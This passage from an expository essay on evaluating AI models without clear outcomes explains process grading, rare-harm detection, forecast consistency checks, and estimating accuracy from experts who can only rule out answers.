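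The other objection is that the results of the most valuable research may take months or years, as Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Apodex Discovery*. They add that researchers often settle for proxies, such as a laboratory measurement in place of benefit to patients. Their system scores results separately from the record of what an agent did, which is graded on criteria such as whether the agent considered alternatives and supported its claims with evidence. The process grader has no access to the result, so success cannot raise the score for poor work. The system also disqualifies attempts in which the answer leaked.

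Results may never clearly reveal rare harms. If a model's advice killed one patient in 10,000, it would cause an average of 0.8 deaths in a group of 8,000 patients, about the size of each group in the Taiwanese alert trial. If 3.6% of patients died anyway, as in that trial's intervention group, one extra death would be undetectable among about 290 others. A physician reading the advice, however, might catch the mistake before anyone followed it.

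This makes a strong case for checking reasoning when a mistake could be fatal, but the AI judges that passed nearly all the unsafe answers show that the check needs testing too. One test is whether reasoning scores predict results on tasks where results exist. If they don't, there is little reason to trust the scores on tasks where results don't exist.

### Consistency checks

Contradictions between a model's forecasts can prove that some of them are wrong before any result arrives. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate who might win by at least 1% or by at least 5% of the vote. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so it cannot be more likely. If a model gives the 1% margin a 40% chance and the 5% margin a 50% chance, at least one forecast must be wrong by 5 percentage points or more.

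The researchers generated related questions for each original question and had GPT-5.1 answer them separately. They then trained a smaller model to revise the probabilities after reading all the answers and the reasoning behind them. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%, so the reasoning contained information that the probabilities did not.

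Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Someone who gives rain a 0% chance and dry weather a 100% chance every day is consistent but wrong whenever it rains. Another language model, which revised the forecasts without special training, removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. The successful method also learned partly from real outcomes, so its results do not show how well consistency would work alone.

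Grading answers by whether models agree instead is risky, because models can agree on a wrong answer. Some developers already reward a model when its own repeated answers agree. In the laboratory predictions, the agents' rankings correlated at 0.52 with one another but at only 0.33 with the measurements.

### Experts who can only rule out answers

An expert who cannot find the right answer may still recognise a wrong one. A cardiologist might be unable to diagnose a patient but be certain that the cause is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

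Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer in that field is correct. A "yes" supplies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer. If q is the share of ruled-out answers that the model avoided, its estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose each question has four options and the specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of questions chooses it on the other 10%. A wrong answer is the ruled-out option a third of the time, so the model is wrong on an estimated 30% of questions. Its estimated accuracy is therefore 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

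Each "no" carries less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more of them. To match the precision of n correct answers, it takes

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

judgments of this kind. In the example, 386 would be as informative as 100 correct answers. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, which improved the agents' performance.

The specialists must be right about their own fields, because the formula magnifies their mistakes. If they wrongly rule out the correct answer in 2% of cases, a perfect model with four options scores 94%. A model that makes the same mistakes as the specialists avoids that penalty, so the method still penalizes models for being right where experts are wrong, though less than grading by agreement with experts does. The method also needs a fixed list of options that includes the correct answer. Exam questions provide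 one, but patients asking for advice usually don't.
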